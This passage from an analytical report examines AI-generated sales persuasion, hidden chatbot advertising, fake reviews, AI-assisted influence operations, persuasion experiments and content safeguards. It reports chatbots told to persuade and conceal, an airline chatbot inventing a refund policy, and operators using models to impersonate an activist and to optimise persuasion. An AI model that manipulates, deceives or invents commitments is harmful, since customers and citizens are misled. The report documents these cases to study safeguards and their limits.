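A shop could hold every reply until an employee had approved it. The typical participant in the book experiment finished the whole task, including the surveys, in about 11 minutes, so even a short delay before each reply would make the service much slower. The shop would also lose much of the saving that made a chatbot attractive.

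Reviewing the instructions is more practical, and it would have exposed the book chatbots, whose instructions openly called for persuasion and, in one version, concealment. It works less well for a mild suggestion like the one in the flight test, because a reviewer could not have worked out its effects from the wording. The same wording led one model to recommend the expensive flight three times as often as another did, and led many models to treat richer and poorer customers differently.

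Sometimes the harmful statement has no basis in the chatbot's instructions. Wu and colleagues mention Air Canada, whose customer service chatbot promised a refund under a policy that did not exist. The airline eventually had to honour the promise. Human review of the airline's real refund policy would not have prevented the mistake.

An operator can still read transcripts and correct the system for later customers, but the customer in the transcript has already received the advice and may have acted on it.

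### Advertising inside chatbot answers

Advertisers can also reach people who are not shopping. In an early study, *Commercialized Generative AI*, Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2023) tested whether language models could hide advertising in answers to ordinary questions. They gave a model a finished answer and a brand name, and asked it to rewrite the answer to include the brand. Three people then scored the results from 0 to 2 for how unobtrusive the advertising was.

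The models did badly when the brand had nothing to do with the subject. GPT-3.5 added a promotional sentence at the end, beginning "On a separate note". GPT-4 ended a summary of the 2018 Turkish elections by remarking that "many people relied on Samsung devices to stay informed". This was one of the best attempts on that subject and scored 1. Subjects related to the brand were much easier. You Chat, an assistant from the search company You.com, earned a perfect score for a chocolate cake recipe that listed a tablespoon of Nescafé among the ingredients. A reader might buy the brand without realising that the mention was an advertisement.

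The 2023 test did not measure whether readers noticed. Tang, Sun and colleagues later built a chatbot that inserted personalised advertising into its answers (*Ads That Talk Back*). According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), their study of 179 people found that users often failed to recognise the advertisements and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising. As with a sales chatbot, a human reviewer has no fixed advertisement to check beforehand if the model writes the brand into an answer to one person's question.

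The large AI companies have so far taken a different approach. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to label them, separate them visually from the answer and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It also showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18 or in conversations near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion by the end of August, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service by late October.

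Advertisers submit these advertisements, so people could review the text before anyone sees it, but they cannot review every pairing of an advertisement with a conversation in advance. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model interprets the user's intentions over several messages to help select the advertisement. An honest loan advertisement that would be harmless below a question about buying a car might harm someone whose conversation shows they are already deep in debt.

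*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the main companies' advertising policies. Google can place advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Anthropic says that Claude will remain free of advertising. Microsoft's Copilot places advertisements below its answers and adds an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Unless Microsoft uses only stock phrases, this explanation is new text that nobody could have approved in advance, even if a person approved the advertisement itself.

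The same comparison found no publicly documented commercial system that openly auctions places inside generated answers, and *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) stated in March that no company had yet deployed advertising of this kind. An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the answer and separate from it. Outsiders can easily check this layout, but they would find it harder to check that sponsors don't influence the answer, because a biased recommendation can look like an ordinary opinion.

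Paid content can also appear in a chatbot's answers even if its maker sells no advertising. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside tools such as a shop's product search. The tool returns results to the model, which may or may not include them in its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). They could not examine servers that required a login, so the true share could be higher.

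Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Most of the advertisements that the researchers could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys something. Even a labelled item may lose its label when the model summarises the results. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that tools mark each paid item in a separate field, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes.

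A server's operator could review its list of paid links in advance, but the chatbot's maker receives the results only when a user asks a question. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Many tools returned substantially different advertisements when the researchers changed a neutral question about a subject into a request to buy something.

### The trade in fake reviews

A fake review can influence even a buyer who distrusts everything the seller says, because it appears to come from another customer. The seller gives a language model the product name and perhaps a few words of praise, and the model turns them into a believable story.

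Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, offered a tool that generated reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged in its complaint against Rytr that customers had to type very little to get a believable review, and that some had generated tens of thousands, sometimes within one month. This shows how little effort fake reviews now take to produce. But the figure covers only one company's customers and doesn't show how many of the reviews were posted. The share of all online reviews that are both fake and machine-written remains uncertain.

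In December 2024 the FTC voted three to two for a final order barring Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews, arguing that the tool had almost no legitimate use. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the agency, dissented. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency now considered the original complaint inadequate and objected to condemning a service simply because someone could misuse it. The dissenters had a point, since a customer might use such a tool to describe a real experience, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate tens of thousands of reviews in a month.

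The reversal did not affect the FTC's general rule against fake reviews, which took effect on 21 October 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule prohibits writing, selling, buying or spreading reviews, including AI-generated ones, that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what the reviewer experienced. It also covers paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by insiders, review sites that a seller controls but presents as independent, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers or views. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, so 10,000 fake reviews could in theory cost a company about $531 million if a court treated each one as a violation.

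Enforcement started slowly. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies and set aside the Rytr order. KJK (2026), another law firm, lists conduct described in the letters, such as paying employees to solicit five-star reviews from friends and family. The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

*Seeing Stars* (Dudukovich, 2026) describes two public cases that followed in the spring of 2026. In April the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helped children and teenagers grow taller. The agency alleged that employees had posted fake reviews and that the company had rewarded customers for five-star ratings and used invented social media profiles to praise itself. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of advertising local repair businesses that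 did not exist and posting five-star reviews for them. Inside Privacy notes that the complaint seeks civil penalties under the review rule.

As Dudukovich describes them, neither case depended on whether a person or a model had written the reviews. The rule prohibits reviews attributed to someone who does not exist or did not have the experience described. A language model makes the same offence easier to commit on a large scale.

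Unlike a chatbot's sales pitch, a fake review is finished before any buyer reads it, so a person could check it. The first person able to do so is usually the seller who ordered it. The next is a moderator at the shop or review site, who sees only a plausible account of a product. Even a moderator who could recognise machine-written text would still need to know whether the reviewer had bought anything. A shop can check its order records. A site that lists local plumbers could at least confirm that a plumber's business exists, but it may have no record of who hired them.

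## Propaganda: how operators use text generators and what they gain

Faking satisfied customers takes much the same kind of text as faking loyal citizens. In Kenya, one person used Anthropic's model Claude to produce batches of 50 posts that looked like the opinions of ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The person used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands.

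The Kenyan campaign is one of nine influence operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In two of the nine, an advertising or marketing firm ran the propaganda alongside its ordinary business.

### The work that models make cheaper

Operators usually start with a theme, such as corruption in a rival government. They then draft texts, translate them, rewrite them so that they seem to come from different people, and publish them. Language models have reduced the work at every step, but much more at some steps than at others.

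People still choose most of the themes. The Kenyan operator had settled on the messages before using Claude, which mainly supplied volume and a natural tone. But models can help find news that suits a theme. DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet, apparently used one to rate other outlets' articles for importance. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes some of these ratings, which the site published by accident.

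Drafting propaganda now takes far less human effort. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that around the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its busiest. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh whose software requested false news stories from Claude in fixed batches, with little supervision. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 detailed stories. The Russian figures come to only two or three items per employee per week, so unless the count is incomplete, writing cannot have been most of the agency's work even before text generators.

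Translation has become better and cheaper, but clumsy wording can still give foreign operators away. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, whose website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for that coalition. The Russian operators who promoted the institute used ChatGPT for their social media posts and told it to hide any linguistic clues to their nationality.

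Rewriting lets an operator repeat a message without appearing to. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes older campaigns that posted the same message from many accounts, exploiting people's tendency to believe claims they have seen before. Identical posts are easy to connect, but a model can word each one differently, so a moderator who reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong. LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences and signed the results with the names of invented journalists.

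Publishing has changed least. A model can write software that posts on a schedule, but the operator still needs accounts that platforms do not remove and that real people follow. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the operators evidently went ahead without it. They reported that platforms took down almost 200 of their accounts within days. Another user, linked to the Russian network Rybar, asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for campaigns in Africa. The proposals included a network of local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year, little of which would be saved by cheaper writing.

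Operators also use models for office work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also scored employees' articles and asked Claude which employees to dismiss.

### Human editing makes propaganda more persuasive

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the best-known test of machine-written propaganda, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is older than ChatGPT and now long out of date. They chose six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.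 GPT-3 then wrote three versions of each article.

The survey included 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the six subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each. They also rated the claims on the other four without reading about them, which gave the researchers a baseline. One claim was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Another was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

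| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| All of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without those that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda. Human help narrowed the gap. In one version of the test, a person read all 18 articles and discarded two that never made the intended claim. In another, the researchers rewrote the prompts as a fluent English speaker might, stating the main point clearly and using better-written examples. In both versions, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

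Human review does not protect the public if the reviewer wants the text to deceive. Tencent's annotators reviewed advertisements to keep misleading ones from the public. The person who discarded the two articles was also doing human review, but it made the propaganda more convincing because the reviewer was checking whether each article made the propagandist's point.

The highest figure, 52.7%, is probably more than an editor could achieve. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to identify the best article on each subject, and a propagandist would not have those results without running a similar survey. The highest of three uncertain measurements also tends to be an overestimate. The gains from discarding failures and improving the prompts do not depend on knowing the survey results.

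Real operators also review text. Anthropic reports that in a campaign it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, a committee approved content and correctors passed drafts to managers. A Russian operator whose articles appeared on African news sites gave ChatGPT edits and detailed feedback in Russian and said they came from a manager.

DC Weekly published a few articles that ended with notes from the model describing its instructions, such as to take a cynical tone about the American government and NATO. One included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it. An editor who read each article to the end would have deleted these notes, which helped researchers establish when the site had adopted AI and what its operators wanted.

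### A Russian-backed site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly is also unusual because its output can be compared before and after it began using a language model. Before 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost unchanged, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date it rewrote stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site before the operation became public, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

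After the site switched to the model, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues took that earlier level from a busier period, because the operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch. They could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, but the sudden rise is hard to explain without the model.

The operators also began to draw on a wider range of material. Previously, they had depended on a few sites that already took the political line they wanted. With a model, they could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian one in translation, and add the slant themselves. Coverage of guns and crime increased, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

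Wack and colleagues measured this variety using entropy, which is zero when an article belongs wholly to one topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they call it almost a doubling. This average measures the mix of topics within a typical article, not the variety of articles on the site. The change in sources is better evidence that the operators had more to choose from.

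To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen at random from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the operators had matched the persuasiveness of professional writing while publishing more than twice as much.

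Most of this text was probably meant to make DC Weekly look like a real news site, so that readers would trust the occasional story that the operators had invented. The most successful invented story accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The model made the filler text easier to produce, but those members of Congress gave the story an audience that DC Weekly could not have reached alone.

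### How far recent operations reached

AI companies usually rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published and which runs from Category One to Category Six. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform. Category Three means it spread to several communities on several platforms, and an operation enters Category Four when mainstream media carry its material. Because the scale measures where a message travelled, not how many people believed it, a single article in a regional newspaper can put a campaign with almost no followers in Category Four.

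LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Around 70 matching accounts on X promoted them, and more than 250 others posted comments. Anthropic still found little sign of engagement from real people, although it had also intervened early. It put the operation in Category Two. Two campaigns from China, which criticised American data centres and tariffs, did no better. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) places them in Category One.

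In another case, OpenAI could compare the reach of similar texts from different accounts. A user connected with Rybar generated seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Differences in wording may explain some of this gap, but they are very unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference on their own.

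Operations did better when established outlets carried their material. The Russian operator with a demanding manager placed articles on several African news sites, often under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found that name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. One of the campaign's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but the campaign still reached the low end of Category Four because of the news articles. The campaign in the Central African Republic also reached Category Four, with daily broadcasts on a local radio station. Across its nine cases, Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material.

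OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. The Russian campaign received the highest rating, although it made little use of AI to write propaganda. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.

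The Russian operators worked through a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently did not know that Russians controlled it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was original research by these employees. But the operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles under false names.

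Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes propagandists using AI for research, writing and adapting material to local audiences. The group had not found the generated text in public use, and saw no breakthrough in the campaigns' capabilities.

### What models can do to opinions and actions

Text that draws little engagement may still be persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI-generated content changed people's beliefs at least as effectively as non-experts did, and in which models matched human experts at writing fixed texts. The largest experiments have tested live conversation, which a propagandist could also use.

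For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 people in Britain to discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4.5 left participants about 10.5 points closer to the model's position than a control group. A 200-word message from the same model moved people by about 7 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

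Giving a model personal details about the participant, or training it on such details, added only 0.43 points on average, less than many people had feared. Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, helped more. Models told to provide information and evidence achieved 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but that is no drawback for a propagandist whose audience does not check.

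An operator can persuade people with a small model. The researchers trained a reward model to predict changes in belief, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a freely available model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop, where no AI company can see what it writes. However, the reward model in the experiment was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was larger than the 8-billion-parameter model alone.

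*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI gets people to act, which a change of opinion may not do. The study involved 14,779 people in Britain and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

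The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. An operation could therefore succeed by mobilising its supporters, even if surveys found that it had changed nobody's mind.

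### Is attention the bottleneck?

These results suggest that a model could have a large effect on an attentive audience, but propagandists rarely have one. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they note that such attention may be hard to get elsewhere. They suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be reaching people or engaging them, since all eight of their strategies worked fairly well once a conversation had begun.

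The records of real campaigns support this view. Replacing a fixed message with a conversation made GPT-4.5 about 52% more persuasive, which is a large improvement in persuasion research. But the most popular of the six Rybar-linked posts had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, which had 57, and better writing could not make up for an audience that small. Writing was already fairly cheap for a government, whereas a trusted newspaper or a popular account takes years to build, unless the operator can buy or deceive an existing one.

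The campaigns in company reports may not be typical. Companies report the operations they catch, and they often catch them before or soon after publication, so early detection may partly explain the low reach. They also cannot see what happens on other companies' systems or on models that operators run themselves. The operator of the Chinese campaign against Takaichi described using locally installed Chinese models. But when investigators searched the open internet for that campaign, they found little engagement there either, with at most four views on each of its YouTube videos. Because company reports miss some campaigns, it is unsafe to conclude from them that AI propaganda always fails, but this gap is not evidence that it succeeds.

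Some operators already have an audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and Russian state broadcasters reach listeners on several continents. A model can help them publish more, in more languages, with the same staff. This is more worrying because, in the petition experiments, the people most easily moved to act were those who already agreed, and a partisan channel is full of such people. But the participants signed after a personal conversation, and a Telegram post may not have the same effect.

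Fluent writing can also help operators win an audience, because editors are more likely to accept a fluent article than a clumsy one. Outlets published both the fictitious Dr Godsin and the fake Iranian journalists, but how much the models contributed is unclear. OpenAI could not confirm how a similar campaign in Argentina had persuaded regional news sites to take its articles, and the Russian research centre in Latin America obtained its Category Five rating largely through human work.

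Operators who use conversation might not need a large audience. The campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts and imitate his style. It then used the cloned account for live political discussions with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. They already trusted the activist, so the operators did not have to earn their attention. Of all these campaigns, this one came closest to the conditions of the persuasion experiments. Anthropic does not report whether the discussions changed anyone's mind.

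There is strong evidence that generated text does not attract an audience by itself, but much weaker evidence about how it affects an audience once one exists. The experiments measured the opinions and actions of people who had agreed to take part in research, while the companies measured views, followers and news coverage but not beliefs. Even the survey about DC Weekly questioned paid volunteers rather than the site's readers.

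Even wide reach would not show that a campaign had an effect. The Internet Research Agency's material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still disagree about whether it influenced them. For an operation without followers, a language model mainly makes it cheaper to produce material that people ignore. It could matter far more for a state broadcaster or a popular partisan channel, but showing this would require comparing people who encountered the campaign in ordinary life with similar people who did not.

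## Filters, blocked topics and refusals

Companies can apply content exclusion, the automatic safeguard, at four points. Developers can clean a model's training data, train it to refuse certain requests or check its output, and a platform can ban a whole category such as political advertising. Each method works with different information. Someone cleaning training data cannot know which product a later advertisement will describe, while software that checks the finished advertisement can compare it with the seller's page.

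### Cleaning the training data

Alibaba's system *CREATER* turned customer reviews into advertisements. Before training it, the developers used rules to remove reviews that were abusive, repetitive or the wrong length. They also used a spam detector trained on review text and signs of fraud. About 1.47 million reviews remained.

Filters like these detect bad language and spam, but a model can still turn a clean review into an advertisement with unsupported claims. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wrote that some fruit was fresh, sweet and reasonably priced. The generated advertisement added that the portion was big. A filter for abusive words would not catch that addition. The developers considered this text more likely to attract users than the alternatives.

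The developers of JD.com's system, described in *Design Your Ad*, used a language model to remove training examples whose advertising text made claims that the seller's stated selling points did not support. In a test on 500 products, people judged 98.2% of the trained system's texts usable, based mainly on accuracy and fluency. But three general models without this training scored between 97.0% and 99.6%, so the test provides no evidence that removing those examples made a difference.

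A model trained only on accurate advertisements can still write false ones. Every seller in the training data who advertised free shipping may have offered it, but the claim is false when the model writes it for a seller who charges for shipping. To catch the error, a person or a program has to compare the new advertisement with the seller's page.

### Microsoft's lists of risky phrases

Microsoft used similar checks on the training data and finished text of a system that wrote search advertisements from advertisers' web pages. The system, described in *DeepGen* (Golobokov, Chai and colleagues, 2022), supplied about 4% of the advertisements on Bing at the time. Without checks, the model sometimes invented popular offers such as a 15% discount.

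The team compiled a list of phrases that were often wrong, such as "Free Return", by studying advertisements that human judges had marked down. Software looked for these phrases, brand names and web addresses, and checked them against the advertiser's page. Professional judges then rated samples of 500 to 1,000 advertisements.

| Advertisements | Share supported by the advertiser's page |
|---|---|
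| Generated without checks | 91.1% |
| Generated after checks on the training data | 95.6% |
| Generated, then checked | 95.6% |
| Generated with both checks | 97.0% |
| Written by advertisers | 92.7% |

Each check on its own roughly halved the share of unsupported advertisements. The further gain from using both could be due to chance. Advertisers' own texts were unsupported more often than the checked ones, but this does not prove that the advertisers lied, since they may have had real offers their pages did not mention.

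The check on finished text removed about 15% of the generated copy, but only about 9% of unchecked advertisements were unsupported, so it must have removed many accurate ones too. Of 1,000 unchecked advertisements, about 89 would be unsupported. The software would remove 150, and 4.4% of the other 850, or about 37, would still be unsupported. It would therefore catch about 52 of the 89, a little under 60%, and also remove about 98 accurate advertisements. These figures are rough, because the judges' samples gave large advertisers less weight than they had in the system's output.

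Microsoft could tolerate so many false alarms because it could replace the blocked advertisements with output from other models or text copied from the advertiser's page. The bad advertisements that the filter missed are harder to deal with, because a phrase list built from the judges' past findings will not catch a false claim that nobody has noticed yet, or one that uses ordinary words.

### Baidu's filters and the 10,000 known faults

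Baidu's current system, described in *Interactor*, combines more than 100 rules with models that look for harmful or prohibited text. The software checks each description before storing it, and checks text written by advertisers in the same way. The rules are stricter for sensitive subjects. A health advertisement may not make claims about treatment, diagnosis or medication without sufficient evidence, and a financial one may not make unsupported claims about investments, loans or credit. Every day, the filters delete 4.3% of new health descriptions and 2.7% of new financial ones.

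Before a live trial, the developers ran the filters on more than 10,000 descriptions that people had marked as unsuitable, for example because they exaggerated what the seller's page offered. The filters removed all of them. The developers took this as direct evidence that the filters work.

The filters' perfect result on the 10,000 bad descriptions is good evidence that they recognise faults people have already found, but it cannot show how they handle faults people missed. Suppose a model had written 20,000 bad descriptions and the reviewers had noticed only half. A filter that caught those 10,000 and none of the others would achieve the same perfect result with a true catch rate of 50%. The test may also have been easier than it sounds, because Baidu updates its rules when human evaluation reveals new problems, and some of the 10,000 descriptions may already have shaped the filters. The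 test included no acceptable descriptions, so it could not measure false alarms.

The figures for health advertising give more reason to doubt the filters. On a separate test set, the system's health descriptions scored 0.859 for faithfulness, so about 14.1% contained something the seller's page did not support. The filters delete only 4.3%. If both figures applied to the same descriptions, the filters could have caught at most 30% of the unfaithful ones, and about one in ten of those that passed would still have contained an unsupported claim. The same calculation for finance, where 7.7% were unfaithful, gives at most 35%.

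The two figures are not strictly comparable. The faithfulness score comes from ten candidate texts for each case in a test set, whereas the deletion rate comes from daily production. A description fails the faithfulness test if it contains a single detail that is not on the seller's page. An unsupported promise of 24-hour customer service would therefore fail, but it might not break any of Baidu's rules about health claims. The filters may also delete faithful descriptions for other reasons, in which case they catch even fewer of the unfaithful ones than the calculation suggests. A language model scored the faithfulness test and may have been too strict or too lenient.

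These differences could explain much of the gap, but the perfect result on known faults still should not be treated as the catch rate in daily use. To estimate that rate, someone would have to check a random sample of the descriptions that passed the filters against the sellers' pages.

Baidu's sample audits measured the general quality of descriptions. Before the launch, Baidu compared 400 descriptions from each system, and the share in the top grade was 7 percentage points higher for the new system. In the monthly audit for June 2026, that share was 9 points higher than in the first three weeks of May. These results are convincing evidence that the average description improved, but not that few deceptive ones remain. Users can report an advertisement with a button beside it, but people have already seen it by the time Baidu can remove it.

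Platforms that check finished advertisements can also miss outright fraud. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission found millions of deceptive advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures appearing to recommend an investment.

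### Refusals and retraining

A model can prevent text from being written by refusing a request that reveals a harmful purpose, but many requests do not reveal one. The Kenyan posts praising the energy minister, for example, could have come from an honest supporter. They were deceptive because the plan was to publish them as the opinions of many different people.

Models, even those from the same company, have also differed in how they respond to openly harmful requests. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, asked seven models for articles in the style of propaganda, based on claims from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 refused, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 complied. A classifier trained to recognise propaganda flagged 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral and 77% of those from Llama. All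 seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how often current models refuse.

As a simple safeguard, the researchers then gave the models a standing instruction to be factual and not to produce propaganda, followed by the same requests. The classifier still flagged 99% of GPT-4o's articles.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers prepared pairs of articles about the same claim, one propagandistic and one neutral, and trained Llama to prefer the neutral version. They compared three training methods on 250 claims that were not in the training data.

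| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda |
|---|---|
| Original | 77% |
| Trained to prefer neutral articles over propaganda (DPO) | 28% |
| Trained to imitate neutral articles (SFT) | 14% |
| Trained to do both at once (ORPO) | 10% |

The most effective method reduced the average number of propaganda techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, from 24.1 to 1.8 per article. Two people who checked 50 of the resulting model's articles without knowing their origin agreed almost completely that the articles were not propaganda.

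This is strong evidence that developers can train a model away from a propagandistic style. But the retrained model learned to write a calmer article about the same claim, not to check whether the claim was true. A calm article may also be just as persuasive, and Jose and colleagues measured only the articles' style, not their effect on readers. In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to provide information and evidence changed opinions more than models simply told to be persuasive.

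Retraining also has no effect on operators who use a different model. ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi did not stop the people behind it.

### Banning political advertising

Banning a whole category of content avoids some of the hardest judgements. A platform that bans political advertisements, for example, has to decide whether an advertisement is political, but not whether it is true or manipulative.

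Google and Meta chose this approach in the European Union. Since 10 October 2025, an EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has required platforms to label political advertisements, keep an archive of them and disclose how much advertisers spent and whom they targeted. Google stopped accepting such advertisements in September 2025, and Meta followed on 6 October. Meta called the requirements unworkable and complained of legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). According to the website Pulse Z, Google gave similar reasons and pointed to the lack of a reliable central database of votes in the 27 member states. TikTok had banned political advertising in 2019.

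The bans greatly reduced political advertising. Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) found in *The Houdini Ads* that by December 2025 most of Hungary's major political advertisers either had no active ads or ran ads that were much less political. Political advertisers in Hungary had spent about €10.6 million on the two companies' platforms in the first nine months of the year.

Some political advertisements still got through, and several audits have counted them. Hunyadi and colleagues followed a pro-government group that advertised AI-generated videos. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports a later count of advertisements by candidates of Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) covers the campaign before the Hungarian election in April 2026, and Carolan's *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*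 (2026) describes an audit of the Cypriot election in May 2026.

| Advertisements | Platform | Number counted | Number removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hungarian group, October to December 2025 | Meta | 76 | 47 | Hunyadi and colleagues |
| 14 Fidesz candidates, January 2026 | Meta | 181 | 19 | SeeCheck |
| Reported to Google before the Hungarian election | Google | 15 | 0 | Alliance4Europe |
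| Cypriot election | Meta | At least 2,457 | Under 1% while active | Carolan |
| Cypriot election | TikTok | 887 | 1 by 16 May | Carolan |

These numbers show how unreliable the checks were for advertisers who kept trying. They do not measure the bans' overall catch rate, because they leave out advertisers who obeyed the rules and may leave out advertisements that the platforms rejected immediately. Meta missed about 90% of the Fidesz candidates' advertisements. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites a similar estimate from before the ban, that Meta's systems in the EU missed 92.3% of political advertisements whose sponsors had not declared them.

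Many removals came too late to have much effect. Meta removed 47 of the Hungarian group's advertisements, but 18 of them had already been running for at least a week. The group's most popular video had 28 million views, in a country of fewer than 10 million people, whereas a video that the group did not advertise had 28,000. Meta's decisions were also inconsistent. The group advertised one video in 30 versions that differed only in target audience, and Meta classified 21 of them as political and nine as not political.

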